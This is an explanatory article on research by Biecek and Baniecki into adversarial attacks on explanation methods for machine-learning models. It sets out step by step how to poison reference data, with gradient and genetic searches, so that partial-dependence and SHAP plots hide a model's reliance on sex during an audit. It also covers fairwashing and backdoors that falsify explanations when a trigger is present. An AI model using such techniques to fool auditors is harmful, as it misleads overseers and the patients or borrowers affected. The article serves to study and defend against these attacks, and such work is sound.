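# Przemysław Biecek's work on adversarial attacks against explanation methods

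## What a model explanation is calculated from, and who can tamper with it

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) methods show which inputs drive a machine-learning model's predictions, or how they do so. People use them because a modern model can have too many parameters for anyone to read its reasoning from them, yet a doctor or lender may still have to account for its predictions. But an explanation is also calculated, and someone who controls what goes into the calculation can falsify the explanation. Przemysław Biecek, a Polish mathematician and computer scientist, builds software that explains models and, with Hubert Baniecki, has studied how an attacker can make the explanations misleading.

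On his professional home page, *AI is broken, and we are here to fix it*, Biecek lists himself as a professor at both the University of Warsaw and the Warsaw University of Technology, and as leader of MI2.AI, a research group with members from both universities. Biecek's best-known software, DALEX, has had more than two million downloads, according to Baran's (2026) notice from the Foundation for Polish Science, *Prof. dr hab. inż. Przemysław Biecek i prof. dr hab. Agnieszka Szuster-Ciesielska*. With Tomasz Burzykowski, he wrote *Explanatory Model Analysis* (2021), a textbook of explanation methods that uses DALEX for its examples.

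Baniecki, a doctoral student in Biecek's group, is the first author of the papers on attacks. In *Fooling Partial Dependence via Data Poisoning*, Baniecki, Kretowicz and Biecek (2021) showed how to distort partial dependence, a popular kind of explanation, by editing data. The paper appeared at the ECML PKDD machine-learning conference in 2022. In *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, Baniecki and Biecek (2023) surveyed more than fifty papers on attacks against explanations and defences against them. In *Position*, Biecek and Samek (2024) argue that the field has paid too much attention to explanations that reassure a model's users, and too little to explanations that help specialists, such as auditors, question the model and find its faults.

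### Local and global explanations

A post-hoc explanation is calculated from a finished model, unlike the explanation provided by a model's own structure. DALEX produces post-hoc explanations. Biecek (2018), in *DALEX*, assumed only that a program can call a model's predict function on any rows of data. The user supplies that function and a validation dataset, and the software calculates explanations from them without needing to inspect the model's internals. Some functions in the package produce local explanations, which explain a single prediction, such as one patient's high risk score. Others produce global explanations, which describe the model's behaviour over a whole dataset, such as how predicted risk changes with age.

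Partial dependence (PD) is a global explanation of the effect of one variable. For a model f, a dataset of N rows and a variable c, its value at z is

PD(z) = (1/N) Σ f(row i with variable c set to z),

where the sum runs over all N rows. To draw the curve for age, the software writes 40 into the age column of every row, leaves the other columns as they were, collects the model's predictions and averages them. It repeats this for other ages and joins the points. The formula estimates the model's expected prediction at age z, with the other variables spread as they are in the population that the rows came from.

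The textbook's chapter *Partial-dependence Profiles* describes the same curve as an average of single-row curves, each showing how one person's prediction would change if only their age were different. Its example is a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, predicting who survived the sinking of the Titanic. Most of the single-row curves drop substantially between the ages of 2 and 18, but the women's predictions are more stable across ages than the men's, so the overall average describes neither group exactly. By default, DALEX averages over 100 randomly chosen rows, and the chapter notes that two runs may therefore give slightly different plots. PD can also mislead when nobody has tampered with it. The chapter advises against using it for correlated variables. For example, setting a flat's area to 20 square metres in every row creates five-room flats of that size, and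 the average includes the model's predictions for them.

SHAP is a feature attribution method, which means it scores each input variable's contribution to a prediction. The calculation starts from the model's average prediction, adds the actual values from one row a variable at a time, and records the change in the prediction at each step. When variables interact, these changes depend on the order in which the variables are added, so SHAP averages over orderings, as the chapter *Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) for Average Attributions* explains. The scores are local, but summing their absolute values over many rows gives a global ranking of the variables. Because the starting average comes from a dataset, SHAP depends on that dataset, as PD does.

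LIME also explains one prediction. It makes altered copies of a row, runs them through the model, and fits a simple model to the outputs, as InterpretML's *Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations* describes. The user then reads the simple model, which is meant to hold only near that row, in place of the complicated one. For images, the usual explanation is a saliency map, which marks the pixels that matter most to the predicted label. The most basic version takes the gradient of the label's score with respect to each pixel, so a pixel stands out if a tiny change in it would change the score a lot.

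### An explanation as a function of model and data

Baniecki and Biecek write an explanation as g(f, X), where f is the model and X the dataset, or g(f, x) when it concerns a single input x. The whole line of work relies on the fact that changing either the model or the data can change the explanation. People commonly treat the dataset as fixed and read the explanation as a fact about the model alone. Baniecki and colleagues call the dataset "a single point of failure" for this reason.

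An invented example shows how much someone can alter an explanation by changing only the reference data, the dataset on which it is calculated. Suppose a model predicts a risk of 0.2 for every patient with normal blood pressure, whatever their age. For patients with high blood pressure, it predicts 0.2 at age 40 and 0.8 at age 70. If five of the ten patients in the reference data have high blood pressure, the PD curve for age rises from 0.2 at age 40 to 0.5 at age 70. If someone changes four of those five readings to normal, the curve rises only from 0.2 to 0.26. The model and the age column stay the same, and the recorded ages don't affect the curve anyway because the calculation overwrites them.

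The example works because age and blood pressure interact in the model. If ten more years added the same amount to everyone's risk, all the single-row curves would be parallel, and editing the blood pressure readings could raise or lower the average curve but not change its slope. An attacker who wants to change the curve's shape therefore needs a model with interactions, and complex models tend to have many.

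Research on fooling models began with their predictions. An ordinary adversarial example is an input, typically an image, altered slightly from x to x′ so that the model f misclassifies it and f(x′) differs from f(x). An attack on an explanation aims to make the explanation g(f, x′) differ from g(f, x) while keeping f(x′) close to f(x), so anyone who checks only the prediction finds nothing wrong.

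Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, did this to saliency maps. Their motivating case was a pathology image that a network labels malignant. A doctor might use the saliency map to choose a biopsy site, and it would be disturbing if a visually identical image, also labelled malignant, had a map that pointed to another site. The attack searches for the change to an image that changes its map the most without changing the predicted label or altering any pixel by more than a small fixed amount. It takes 300 small steps, each in a direction that increases the difference between the old map and the new one, and keeps the image with the largest difference among those that still have the original label. One version lowers the importance of the pixels that were originally most important, another shifts the map's centre of mass, and a third increases the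 importance of a region that the attacker has chosen.

Ghorbani and colleagues tried the attack on 512 correctly classified photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection, with three ways of computing the map. All three were vulnerable, and in their examples the highlighted area moved to parts of the picture that a person would not think relevant. They attribute this to the shape of a deep network's decision boundary, which consists of many nearly flat pieces. Near a join between two pieces, a small change to the image can sharply change the gradient's direction without changing the label. Baniecki and Biecek also attribute the weakness more to the network than to the explanation method.

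Editing the reference data behind a PD curve leaves even less to notice. Ghorbani and colleagues had to alter the image being explained while keeping its predicted label the same. For PD, the attacker changes only the rows that the curve averages over. The model and its predictions for real patients stay the same, so the attack needs no constraint to protect them.

### The audit scenario

Baniecki and colleagues describe their attack in the setting of an audit involving a model's developer, an auditor, and the people who receive the model's predictions. Their example is a model that predicts heart attacks, which they assume should ignore a patient's sex even though sex might be a valuable predictor. The auditor checks this with a PD plot for sex. The developer alters some of the other columns in the dataset before supplying it for the plot, so the plot shows no difference between the sexes.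 The auditor then has no reason to object, and patients continue to receive predictions that depend on their sex. A developer can also use the method to produce evidence that a model is unfair.

The developer in this scenario has the model and the original data, and can calculate in advance what the auditor's plot will show. The developer alters only the dataset used for the audit. The auditor can run the model and inspect the supplied rows, but can't tell whether they are genuine without access to the original data. The recipients see only their predictions. They take no part in the audit and can't alter anything, though they are harmed if it fails.

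The attack depends heavily on the auditor not having the original data, which Baniecki and colleagues list first among the limitations of their study. An auditor who could draw a sample from the hospital's own records could compare the supplied rows with it. They also assume that the attacker can change the data at will. They answer the objection that somebody would spot the changes by arguing that models in practice use dozens of variables, and that a person looking at the dataset may well miss a minor shift. They cite no real case of such fraud and write that they hope there are none.

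Anyone who chooses or handles the reference data before the plot reaches its reader, not just the developer, has the opportunity to tamper with the explanation. Baniecki and colleagues mention researchers who might use a poisoned dataset to support a false account of some phenomenon, and auditors who might conceal what a model does.

### Attacks before 2021

Baniecki and Biecek regard a paper by Ghorbani and colleagues, published at a conference in 2019, as the first to propose an adversarial attack on an explanation method. In the same year, Dombrowski and colleagues altered images so that the saliency map matched a picture they had chosen. Other researchers changed the model instead of the data. Baniecki's *Adversarial Attacks on Explainable AI* describes how Heo and colleagues (2019) fine-tuned an image network (trained it a little further) so that it stayed accurate but its explanations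 became uninformative or false. Dimanov and colleagues (2020) used a similar technique to hide unfairness in networks that work on tables of data. Slack and colleagues (2020) built a model that gave biased predictions for real rows and harmless ones for the artificial rows that LIME and SHAP generate, so both methods made it look fair. Aïvodji and colleagues (2019) fitted a second, fair-looking model that closely imitated an unfair one and presented it as the explanation, which they called fairwashing.

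Nearly all of these attacks concerned local explanations, and several concerned only images. An auditor of a credit or medical model is likely to have tabular data and want to know how the model behaves overall, and earlier work had only come close to addressing that case. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) studied global explanations of a model for bail decisions and found that misleading ones changed how far people trusted the model, but they wrote the misleading explanations themselves and did not change the data. The altered networks of Dimanov and colleagues had different PD curves from the originals, but only as a side effect. Fukuchi and colleagues (2020) came closest in method, drawing a biased sample of the data to get a good result on a measure of fairness. Nobody had yet aimed such an attack at PD itself, although it was among the most popular ways of explaining a model for tabular data.

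## Testing whether a partial dependence plot can be moved by changing the data

Baniecki and colleagues also offer their attack on PD as a stress test. They recommend that people run it on their own PD plots before relying on them, to see how far the curve moves when the reference data change. The tester needs the model, the reference data and a variable to explain. The attack edits only the other columns.

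The test has two versions. In a robustness check, the tester searches for the reference data whose curve lies furthest from the original one. In a targeted attack, the tester searches for reference data whose curve matches a chosen shape, such as a flat line in place of a rising one.

### How the search works

Both versions need a measure of the distance between two curves. Baniecki and colleagues take the set Z of points at which the software calculates the curve, square the gap at each point and average the squares:

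‖a − b‖ = (1/|Z|) Σ (a(z) − b(z))²

Let X′ be the original data, X the altered data and T the target curve. The search then tries to make one of these two losses as small as possible:

targeted attack: L(X) = ‖PD(X) − T‖

robustness check: L(X) = −‖PD(X) − PD(X′)‖

The minus sign means that the loss of the robustness check falls as the new curve moves away from the old one.

In a robustness check, the software centres each curve by subtracting its average over Z before measuring the distance. Otherwise the search could succeed by raising every prediction equally, which lifts the whole curve without changing its shape or the apparent effect of the variable. When Baniecki and colleagues tried both options on a small neural network, the curves mostly moved up or down without centring, but changed shape with it.

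For a neural network, the search can follow the gradient of the loss. In the targeted attack, the gradient for the cell in row i and column j is

∂L/∂X(i, j) = (2 / (N|Z|)) Σ [PD(X, z) − T(z)] · ∂f(row i with c set to z)/∂X(i, j),

where the sum runs over the points z. The bracket is the curve's current distance from the target at z. The other factor is the amount by which row i's prediction at z would change if the cell changed slightly. The search moves every cell a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, recalculates the curve and repeats. In a robustness check with centred curves, the original curve takes the place of T and the sign flips. The calculation also subtracts the cell's average effect over all points from its effect at z, so a cell that raises its row's prediction equally everywhere gets no push at all. This search has to start from a slightly noisy copy of the data,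 because at the original data the distance is zero and so is the gradient.

Gradients are useless for a model built from decision trees, because its predictions stay constant and then jump. A tester who can only send rows to the model and read the predictions can't calculate gradients at all. For these cases Baniecki and colleagues use a genetic algorithm. It starts from many copies of the dataset and adds random noise to each. In every round it makes new datasets by combining columns from two existing ones, then adds more noise in proportion to each column's standard deviation. It calculates a PD curve for every dataset and favours the datasets with the lowest loss. It always keeps a few of the best, so the best result never gets worse. The tester can hold chosen columns fixed or keep values within their original range. The algorithm is slow because each round requires a new explanation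 for every dataset.

The genetic search is not specific to PD, which is used only to compute the loss. In *Manipulating SHAP via Adversarial Data Perturbations (Student Abstract)*, Baniecki and Biecek (2022) applied the same idea to SHAP, a feature attribution method. They altered tabular data to change the SHAP explanations, again without needing to know the type of model, and tested this on medical and financial prediction tasks.

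### An example with four rows

Suppose a model predicts 1 when x1 and x2 have the same sign and 0 otherwise. The reference data have four rows, with x2 equal to −2, −1, 1 and 2. When the calculation sets x1 to a positive number, the model predicts 1 for the two rows with positive x2, so the average prediction is 0.5. When it sets x1 to a negative number, the model predicts 1 for the other two rows, and the average is again 0.5. The PD curve is therefore flat, and a reader would conclude that x1 doesn't matter, even though changing its sign reverses every prediction.

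Changing the −1 to 1 edits a single cell and leaves three of the four rows with a positive x2. The PD line, which was flat, now steps up from 0.25 for negative x1 to 0.75 for positive x1.

Changing the 1 to −1 instead would produce an equally large step downwards. Both curves are the same distance from the original, so a robustness check could return either. When Baniecki and colleagues repeated the check on neural networks, the runs settled on two opposite curves, so they advise running it several times. The example also needs the genetic search, because moving x2 from −1 to −0.9 changes no prediction and the gradient therefore doesn't show that crossing zero would.

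### Interactions make the curve movable

The earlier blood pressure example worked only because age and blood pressure interacted in the model. If the explained variable c interacts with nothing, then f = h(x_c) + k(the rest), and

PD(z) = h(z) + the average of k over the rows.

The reference data affect only the average of k, which is the same at every z. Centring subtracts this average and leaves h(z) minus the average of h over Z. Editing the other columns cannot change that difference.

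The tester can therefore do a quick check before any search by drawing each row's curve separately and seeing whether the curves are parallel. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013) introduced these plots in *Peeking Inside the Black Box* as individual conditional expectation (ICE) plots. They noted that the PD curve alone doesn't show whether the row curves are parallel. They also shift the curves to all start from zero, which makes differences in shape easier to see.

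In Goldstein and colleagues' random forest for Boston house prices, the PD curve for the age of the homes was largely flat, even though the shifted curves for individual rows spread apart by up to about 14% of the range of prices. Colouring the curves by number of rooms showed that predicted prices rose with age in neighbourhoods with larger homes and fell in the others. An attacker who wanted a rising or falling PD curve would know from this plot which column to edit.

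The check can also be done numerically. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (2023) measures the average squared distance between the centred row curves and the centred PD curve, and shows that this distance depends only on interactions with the explained variable. Its example is y = x1 + x2 + x3 + x1x2, plus noise. Each row's curve for x1 has a slope of 1 + x2, so the slope of the PD curve is 1 plus the average of x2. Editing x2 therefore tilts the curve, while editing x3 only changes its height.

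Because PD is an average of row curves, an attacker can only produce averages of the row curves the model can generate. The more widely those curves spread, the more plots the attacker can choose from. Parallel curves in the supplied data don't prove that a plot can't be moved, since somebody may already have removed the rows whose curves differ. In the four-row example, a file with x2 equal to 1, 1, 2 and 2 gives four identical curves and hides the interaction completely. The tester therefore has to draw curves for other plausible rows as well. Row curves also show little about the kind of interaction involved, as *Beyond Additive Decompositions* (2026) points out, so they can't replace the search for edits that move the plot.

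### Which models gave way

Baniecki and colleagues ran their tests on two datasets. The Friedman data are artificial, with inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the outcome

y = 10 sin(π·x1·x2) + 20(x3 − 0.5)² + 10x4 + 5x5.

They explained x1, which interacts only with x2. In the heart-disease data, which cover 303 patients and 13 variables, they explained age. The search could change only continuous variables, which left four columns in the heart data.

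They ran the gradient search on neural networks 30 times per setting. Targeted attacks changed whether the curve rose or fell on both datasets, and larger networks were generally easier to fool. They then used the genetic search to compare seven kinds of model, with six robustness checks for each. The linear model's curve didn't move at all on the Friedman data, as expected from the algebra. On the heart data its distance was 2, in units of 10⁻⁶, against 20 for a random forest, 77 for gradient boosting, 133 for nearest neighbours, 451 for a support vector machine (SVM), 501 for a neural network and 798 for a single decision tree. If the linear model was a logistic regression, as is usual for a yes-or-no outcome, its curve moved slightly because logistic regression converts the sum of contributions into a probability, which makes the row curves slightly unparallel.

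They also varied the number of trees in the random forest and gradient boosting models. Unlike a random forest, gradient boosting adds its trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the trees before it. The mean distances were as follows.

| Data and model | 10 trees | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 320 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart, boosting (×10⁻⁶) | 1 | 3 | 29 | 70 | 152 | 321 |
| Heart, random forest (×10⁻⁶) | 62 | 55 | 29 | 21 | 14 | 13 |
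| Friedman, boosting (×10⁻³) | 57 | 114 | 157 | 176 | 189 | 210 |
| Friedman, random forest (×10⁻³) | 233 | 219 | 219 | 201 | 216 | 209 |

Baniecki and colleagues conclude that more complex models have more vulnerable explanations. Their boosting results fit that conclusion, but explanations of the random forests became less vulnerable on the heart data as the forests grew, and hardly changed on the Friedman data. They attribute the difference to the trade-off between bias and variance: averaging more trees makes a forest's predictions less erratic, whereas more rounds of boosting let a model fit finer detail. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026), a later study of cybersecurity classifiers, reports a similar difference for another explanation method, SHAP. When the inputs changed, SHAP attributions drifted more for the boosting model XGBoost than for a random forest, even though XGBoost's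 predictions were about as robust or more so. Those figures come from a single run.

The movements on the heart data are small. The distances are averages of squares, so 321 × 10⁻⁶ corresponds to a typical gap of about 0.018, or less than two percentage points of predicted risk. Even the decision tree's curve moved by less than three points. On the Friedman data, the largest boosting model's curve moved by about 0.46, while the true curve for x1 rises by about 7. These are the largest movements that one search found with a few columns, so the curves may be able to move further, and a low score doesn't prove that a plot is safe.

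Irrelevant variables can make a partial dependence plot easier to move. When Baniecki and colleagues added eight columns of noise to the heart data before training, the distance for a network with three layers of 32 neurons rose from 41 to 227. The extra columns give an attacker more data to edit, and the network may have learned spurious interactions with them. On the Friedman data, however, the distance for a wide single-layer network fell slightly.

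### The age and sex plots

The most striking cases use an SVM trained on the heart data. By changing only resting blood pressure and maximum heart rate, Baniecki and colleagues produced one PD curve that rose with age and another that fell, for the same model. In their audit scenario, they changed three variables to alter the plot for sex. One edited dataset gave a value of about 0.5 for both sexes, which concealed the model's dependence on sex. Another, meant to make the model look unfair, gave a value of about 0.7.

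They describe the edits as slight, based on the Jensen–Shannon distance, which measures how much two distributions differ and is 0 when they are identical. The mean distance was 0.027 for the rising age curve and 0.021 for the falling one. For sex, it was 0.026 in the concealing version and 0.023 in the incriminating one.

These figures may make the edits look smaller than they were. Baniecki and colleagues don't say whether the mean covers all 13 variables or only the altered ones. If it covers all 13, the unchanged columns contribute zeros, and the average distance for the two altered columns in the age plots is about 0.18 and 0.14. For the three altered columns in the sex plots, it is about 0.11 and 0.10. Comparing one column at a time also misses changes in how values are combined across columns, which affect PD.

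### A limit on how far the curve can move

A failed search proves little, because a better one might succeed. Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Global Feature Effect Explanations*, derived a limit that no search can exceed. If the model's predictions always lie between −B and B, then at every point z

|PD(z) before − PD(z) after| ≤ 2B · d,

where d is the total variation distance between the old and new distributions of the other variables. This distance is the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to the same event, and it runs from 0 to 1. The proof takes the change in the probability of each possible row, multiplies it by the model's prediction for that row and adds up the results. No prediction is larger than B in absolute value, and the absolute changes in probability add up to 2d.

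In the four-row example, the edit moves a quarter of the probability from x2 = −1 to x2 = 1, so d is 0.25. Predictions never exceed 1, so B is 1 and the bound is 0.5, twice the actual change of 0.25. Subtracting 1/2 from every prediction lowers both PD curves by the same amount and doesn't change the gap between them. The predictions then run from −1/2 to 1/2, which reduces B to 1/2 and the bound to 0.25, equal to the actual change.

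The same step works for any model that predicts probabilities, so no point on its PD curve can move by more than d. If somebody alters 5 rows out of 100, d is at most 0.05, so no point on the curve can move by more than 0.05. The bound is much weaker if someone changes every row a little. The old and new files may then have no row in common, which makes d equal to 1 if the tester compares the files directly, and the bound then rules out no change to the curve. Baniecki and colleagues estimated the distance numerically in their experiments, and they warn that such estimates are prone to error.

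### Later tests and two alternative curves

The 2024 experiments used neural networks trained on three datasets: Pima, with 768 patients and a diabetes label; HELOC, with 9,871 credit records; and a synthetic set of 5,000 rows. For each network, Baniecki and colleagues explained the most important variable, the least important and one in between. They compared random noise with the genetic search, which could edit only the two most important of the other variables. The search could change the explanation drastically in most cases on Pima but often changed it little on the synthetic data, so a complex model doesn't guarantee that the curve can be moved.

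They also tested conditional dependence, which averages only over rows where the explained variable is close to z. This avoids impossible combinations, such as the tiny five-room flats that PD can create. On average, though, PD changed less when the data was altered. One likely reason is that conditional dependence averages over fewer rows at each point, so each altered row has a larger effect on the average.

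Accumulated local effects (ALE) are another alternative for correlated variables, and *Machine Learning in Epidemiology* (2026) lists them with PD among the most popular global methods. ALE divides the variable's range into short intervals, measures how much predictions change across each interval for the rows in it, and adds up the average changes. Baniecki and colleagues derived a bound for ALE too. The bound grows along the curve because the changes accumulate. It also assumes a limit on how steeply the model's predictions can change, and decision trees have no such limit.

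Baniecki and colleagues then ran a model randomisation test, which checks whether an explanation changes when the model does. They added random noise to the weights of three-layer networks on six datasets, one layer after another, starting from the last. An explanation that describes the model should change a great deal as the noise ruins the model. In many cases ALE changed far less than PD or conditional dependence, which they count as a failure. A curve that stays much the same after the model has stopped working is no use to an auditor, so on this evidence ALE is not a safe replacement for PD.

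### How much the tests establish

The 2022 experiments used small datasets. Baniecki and colleagues reply that people often calculate PD from 100 to 1,000 rows, and that larger datasets might have seemed to exaggerate the results. A larger dataset alone offers little protection against someone who can edit the whole file. The experiments also held categorical variables fixed, which is a more serious limitation. This probably makes the measured vulnerability too low, since a real attacker could also alter a diagnosis or a type of chest pain. Baniecki and colleagues also left out Adult and COMPAS, two datasets common in fairness research, because they consist mainly of categorical variables.

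The loss functions don't penalize conspicuous edits to the data, so even if a robustness check moves the plot a lot, the altered data might not pass inspection. If the auditor can obtain the original data, the tests still measure how strongly a plot depends on its reference data, but they are weaker evidence of whether a fraud would succeed.

Whether the altered plot is false depends on which population it is presented as describing. PD is always an average over some population, and the new curve is the correct average for the altered one. In the four-row example, 0.75 is the model's average prediction for positive x1 when three quarters of the rows have a positive x2. But if a hospital changes its patients' blood pressure readings to get the curve, then presents it as a description of those patients, that description is false. The altered rows may not describe any real population either,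 because the genetic search can keep each column within its original range but doesn't check whether a patient with that combination of values could exist.

The objection also points to an honest use for the same search. Baniecki and colleagues propose studying which edits change a curve to find out which variables interact in the model. In the heart data, the edits to blood pressure and maximum heart rate suggest that the apparent effect of age depends on both. If a clinic's patients differ from the reference data in those two variables, the published curve for age may be wrong for them even if nobody has tampered with it.

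## Matching each kind of attack with a defence

The right defence depends on what the attacker alters. For example, a method that protects against altered images doesn't protect a PD plot calculated from altered rows of data. Baniecki and Biecek's survey pairs attacks with defences. Its tables list 25 papers on attacks against explanations, 21 on defences and eight on fairness measures, all from 2019 to 2023. The list of defences leaves out work that makes explanations more stable without relating to a possible attack.

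### Ten kinds of attack

The fourth column of this table shows what an auditor would find in order, and therefore which checks would miss the attack.

| Attacker alters | Kind of attack | Effect | What stays the same | Defences listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One input | Adversarial example | False explanation of that input | The prediction | Averaging, stable training, certified bounds |
| Reference data | Data poisoning | False global explanation | The model | None |
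| Training data | Data poisoning | Less fair model or false explanations | The training procedure | None |
| Model | Fine-tuning | False explanations of many inputs | Predictions, approximately | Certified bounds |
| Model | Different behaviour on artificial rows | False SHAP and LIME scores | Predictions for real rows | Realistic samples, removal of abnormal rows |
| Model | Fair-looking substitute | Better fairness score | Predictions, approximately | None |
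| Model and input | Backdoor | False explanation when a trigger is present | Predictions | None |
| Model and input | Red herring | Changed prediction and a distracting explanation | Behaviour without the trigger | None |
| Model and input | Full disguise | Changed prediction | The explanation | None |
| Explanation | Trust manipulation | More reassuring explanation | The model, and how closely the explanation fits it | Explanations trained on shifted data |

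A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a trigger switches on. Viering and colleagues (2019) built an image network that recognises an otter with or without a small sticker in the picture, but its saliency map changes drastically when the sticker is there. In the red herring and the full disguise, the trigger also changes the prediction. The red herring produces a map that draws attention elsewhere, while the full disguise produces one that looks as it would have without the attack.

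The defences cover this range unevenly. Sixteen of the 21 address at least one of three attacks: the altered images of Ghorbani and colleagues, those of Dombrowski and colleagues, and the model by Slack and colleagues that behaves differently on the inputs used to explain it. Only two deal with global explanations. One of them, by Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani (2020), uses a simple model as the explanation and trains it to stay accurate when the data shift.

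### Averaging several explanation methods

Rieger and Hansen (2020) proposed the simplest defence against altered images. The defender runs several explanation methods on the image and uses the average of their scores for each pixel. Averaging helps because an image altered to fool one method usually changes the others' scores less.

Suppose three explanation methods each give a region of a scan a score of 0.6, and an attacker alters the scan so that the first method scores that region 0. The average falls by only 0.2, to (0 + 0.6 + 0.6)/3 = 0.4. But averaging limits the damage in this way only if the other two scores stay the same. An attacker who searches for a scan that lowers the average itself will lower all three scores together, and the average will fall to 0 if they all do.

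Noppel (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Environments*, used backdoors to try such a joint attack on image networks. When he built the backdoor to falsify only a simple gradient map, that map's mean squared distance from the picture he wanted was 0.12, while two other kinds of map stayed at about 1.5 and 1.6. When he built it to falsify all three at once, every distance was 0.05 or less. Only one of his three methods, the simple gradient, was among those that Rieger and Hansen averaged. He also notes that an attacker can't know which methods a defender will use and probably can't prepare for all of them. An auditor who averages should therefore choose the methods after receiving the model, and not announce them.

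Averaging requires running every method in full for each explanation. The average is also harder to interpret, because it doesn't fit the definition of any single method.

### Training the model to keep its explanations stable

Another answer to altered images is to train the network so that nearly identical images get nearly identical explanations. Chen and colleagues (2019) add a penalty to the usual training loss:

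loss = prediction error + λ · (change in the explanation under a small change to the input),

where λ sets how much stability matters relative to accuracy. At each step, the training procedure looks for a small change to the image that disturbs the explanation, measures the disturbance, and adjusts the network's weights to reduce it along with the prediction error. Their explanation method is integrated gradients, which adds up the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one.

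Dombrowski and colleagues (2022) instead penalise curvature, the rate at which the gradient changes. If the gradient changes by at most 5 for each unit of movement in the input, an attacker who moves the input by 0.01 can change the gradient by at most 0.05. Reducing the curvature lowers this limit. A related remedy replaces the activation function ReLU, which has a sharp corner at zero, with softplus, a rounded version. This removes the joins between flat pieces that Ghorbani and colleagues blamed for the fragility of saliency maps.

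Calculating the curvature of a large network exactly takes too much computation, so Dombrowski and colleagues approximate it. The penalty of Chen and colleagues also takes a lot of computation, and it may not always be necessary. Noppel compared it with ordinary adversarial training, which trains a network on correctly labelled images altered to change its *predictions*. In his tests, three versions of ordinary adversarial training took 91 to 96 seconds, compared with 612 seconds for the method of Chen and colleagues, and they were enough to protect GradCAM, a saliency map calculated from one layer's activations. He tested only GradCAM, so a defender who uses another kind of map would have to repeat the comparison.

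Stability can also help an attacker, as Noppel points out. Suppose someone alters a scan so that a network labels a malignant tumour benign. If training has made the explanation map stable, it will still highlight the same tissue and nothing will look odd. The defender could require the map to change whenever the label does, but that rule would help an attacker who wants to change both and doesn't care what the new map looks like. No single rule stops both attackers, so the defender has to decide which of them is more likely.

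### Giving SHAP and LIME realistic data

Retraining does not help when the developer is the attacker. Slack and colleagues, for example, built a model that behaves harmlessly only on the artificial rows that LIME and SHAP generate. The model can detect these rows because they often contain combinations that no real person has, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of work experience. In one test, a model that predicted violent crime in US communities relied on the percentage of white residents, but SHAP ranked an irrelevant variable above it.

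One defence is to make the artificial rows so realistic that the model treats them as real. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2021) changed SHAP to draw its replacement values from rows similar to the one it explains, not from the whole dataset. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja (2022) equipped both LIME and SHAP with data generators that learn the patterns in real data and produce new rows that follow them. Shrotri and colleagues (2022) let LIME users rule out impossible combinations of values. Their method also tests for cheating. If the explanation changes a lot once the impossible rows are gone, the model may be treating those rows differently from real ones.

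Carmichael and Scheirer (2023) keep the ordinary samples but remove the suspicious ones:

1. They score each row by how far it lies from its nearest neighbours, taking into account the label that the model gives it.
2. They compare the scores of the real rows with those of the artificial rows.
3. If the two sets of scores differ by more than a threshold chosen by the user, they treat the model as suspect.
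4. They discard the abnormal rows and calculate the explanation from the rest.

In the crime example, this defence produced an explanation that was close to the original and again put the percentage of white residents at the top. Baniecki and Biecek describe the attack as only partially uncovered.

All these defences need genuine data to define what counts as realistic. If an auditor gets that data from the developer, the developer has another chance to cheat. Realistic sampling also changes what SHAP measures. It no longer shows how the model reacts to unusual combinations of feature values, which an auditor may also want to know.

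In *Rule of Thumb*, Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026) avoid artificial rows by using real rows with the model's recorded predictions. They fit a sum of separate functions, one for each variable, to reproduce those predictions. During fitting they repeatedly hide a random selection of the variables, so each function has to capture how much its own variable reveals about the prediction. The variable with the largest contribution for a given row is ranked as the most important. In each of ten experiments with Slack and colleagues' attack, this method ranked the sensitive variable first in more than 89% of cases, and in six of the experiments it did so in all cases. SHAP and LIME ranked it first in no more than 5% of cases, with one exception.

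The protection comes from what Rule of Thumb measures, which is how well a variable helps someone guess the prediction. SHAP measures how the prediction changes when the variable changes. For one patient in a diabetes dataset, age raised the predicted risk according to SHAP and lowered it according to Rule of Thumb. A variable can also score highly under Rule of Thumb without being an input to the model. If a lender's model uses postcodes, and postcodes correlate with ethnicity, then ethnicity helps to predict the model's decisions. A discrimination inquiry may need exactly this information, but it doesn't prove that the model uses ethnicity. Because the method learns from a set of recorded predictions, whoever selects the records can still influence the result.

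Better sampling can't help someone who receives only a finished explanation from a company's server. Le Merrer and Trédan (2020) studied a provider that makes biased decisions and explains them with a different, fair-looking model. A customer could in principle catch the provider by finding inconsistencies among its explanations, but in the paper's experiments this took an impractically large number of requests.

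### Proving that no small change can succeed

The defences so far make attacks harder but do not rule them out. Wicker and colleagues (2023) train networks for which they can prove that no false explanation exists within a stated range of inputs or model weights. Their method therefore defends against both altered images and the fine-tuned networks of Heo and colleagues.

For example, suppose a model with weight w and input x outputs wx², and the explanation is its gradient, 2wx. If x lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and w between 1.9 and 2.1, the gradient must lie between 2 · 1.9 · 0.9 = 3.42 and 2 · 2.1 · 1.1 = 4.62. No attack within those ranges can make the variable look irrelevant or reverse the sign of its effect.

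The guarantee covers only changes within the ranges used in the proof, so it doesn't protect against an attacker who makes a larger change. In a deep network, ranges calculated layer by layer also tend to widen, and the final range may include both positive and negative values even when no real attack could reverse the sign. A failed proof therefore doesn't show that an explanation is vulnerable. Many proofs concern the plain gradient, while the maps that people look at often use absolute values and merge the three colour channels. Noppel warns that the guarantees don't automatically carry over to these maps.

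### Whether people notice

These technical defences matter more because people can't always spot false explanations by eye. Schneider and colleagues (2022) recruited 140 people online and showed them a model's verdicts on whether film reviews were positive or negative. Each verdict came with an explanation, which the researchers had sometimes manipulated. The participants had to decide whether each verdict was correct, and gave 3,500 answers in all. The manipulated explanations deceived many of them.

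Anyone can judge the tone of a film review without help, so the participants had a good chance of noticing that something was wrong. A doctor looking at a subtle scan or an auditor with thousands of credit records would probably find this harder. But the participants were not specialists and had no reason to suspect fraud, so the result may overstate how easily a trained auditor would be fooled.

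### Gaps in the survey and later work

Baniecki and Biecek found no clear defence against backdoors, data poisoning, or attacks on language models and concept-based explanations. They also noted that nobody had explored adapting attacks on explanations to a particular defence. Later work has partly filled some of these gaps.

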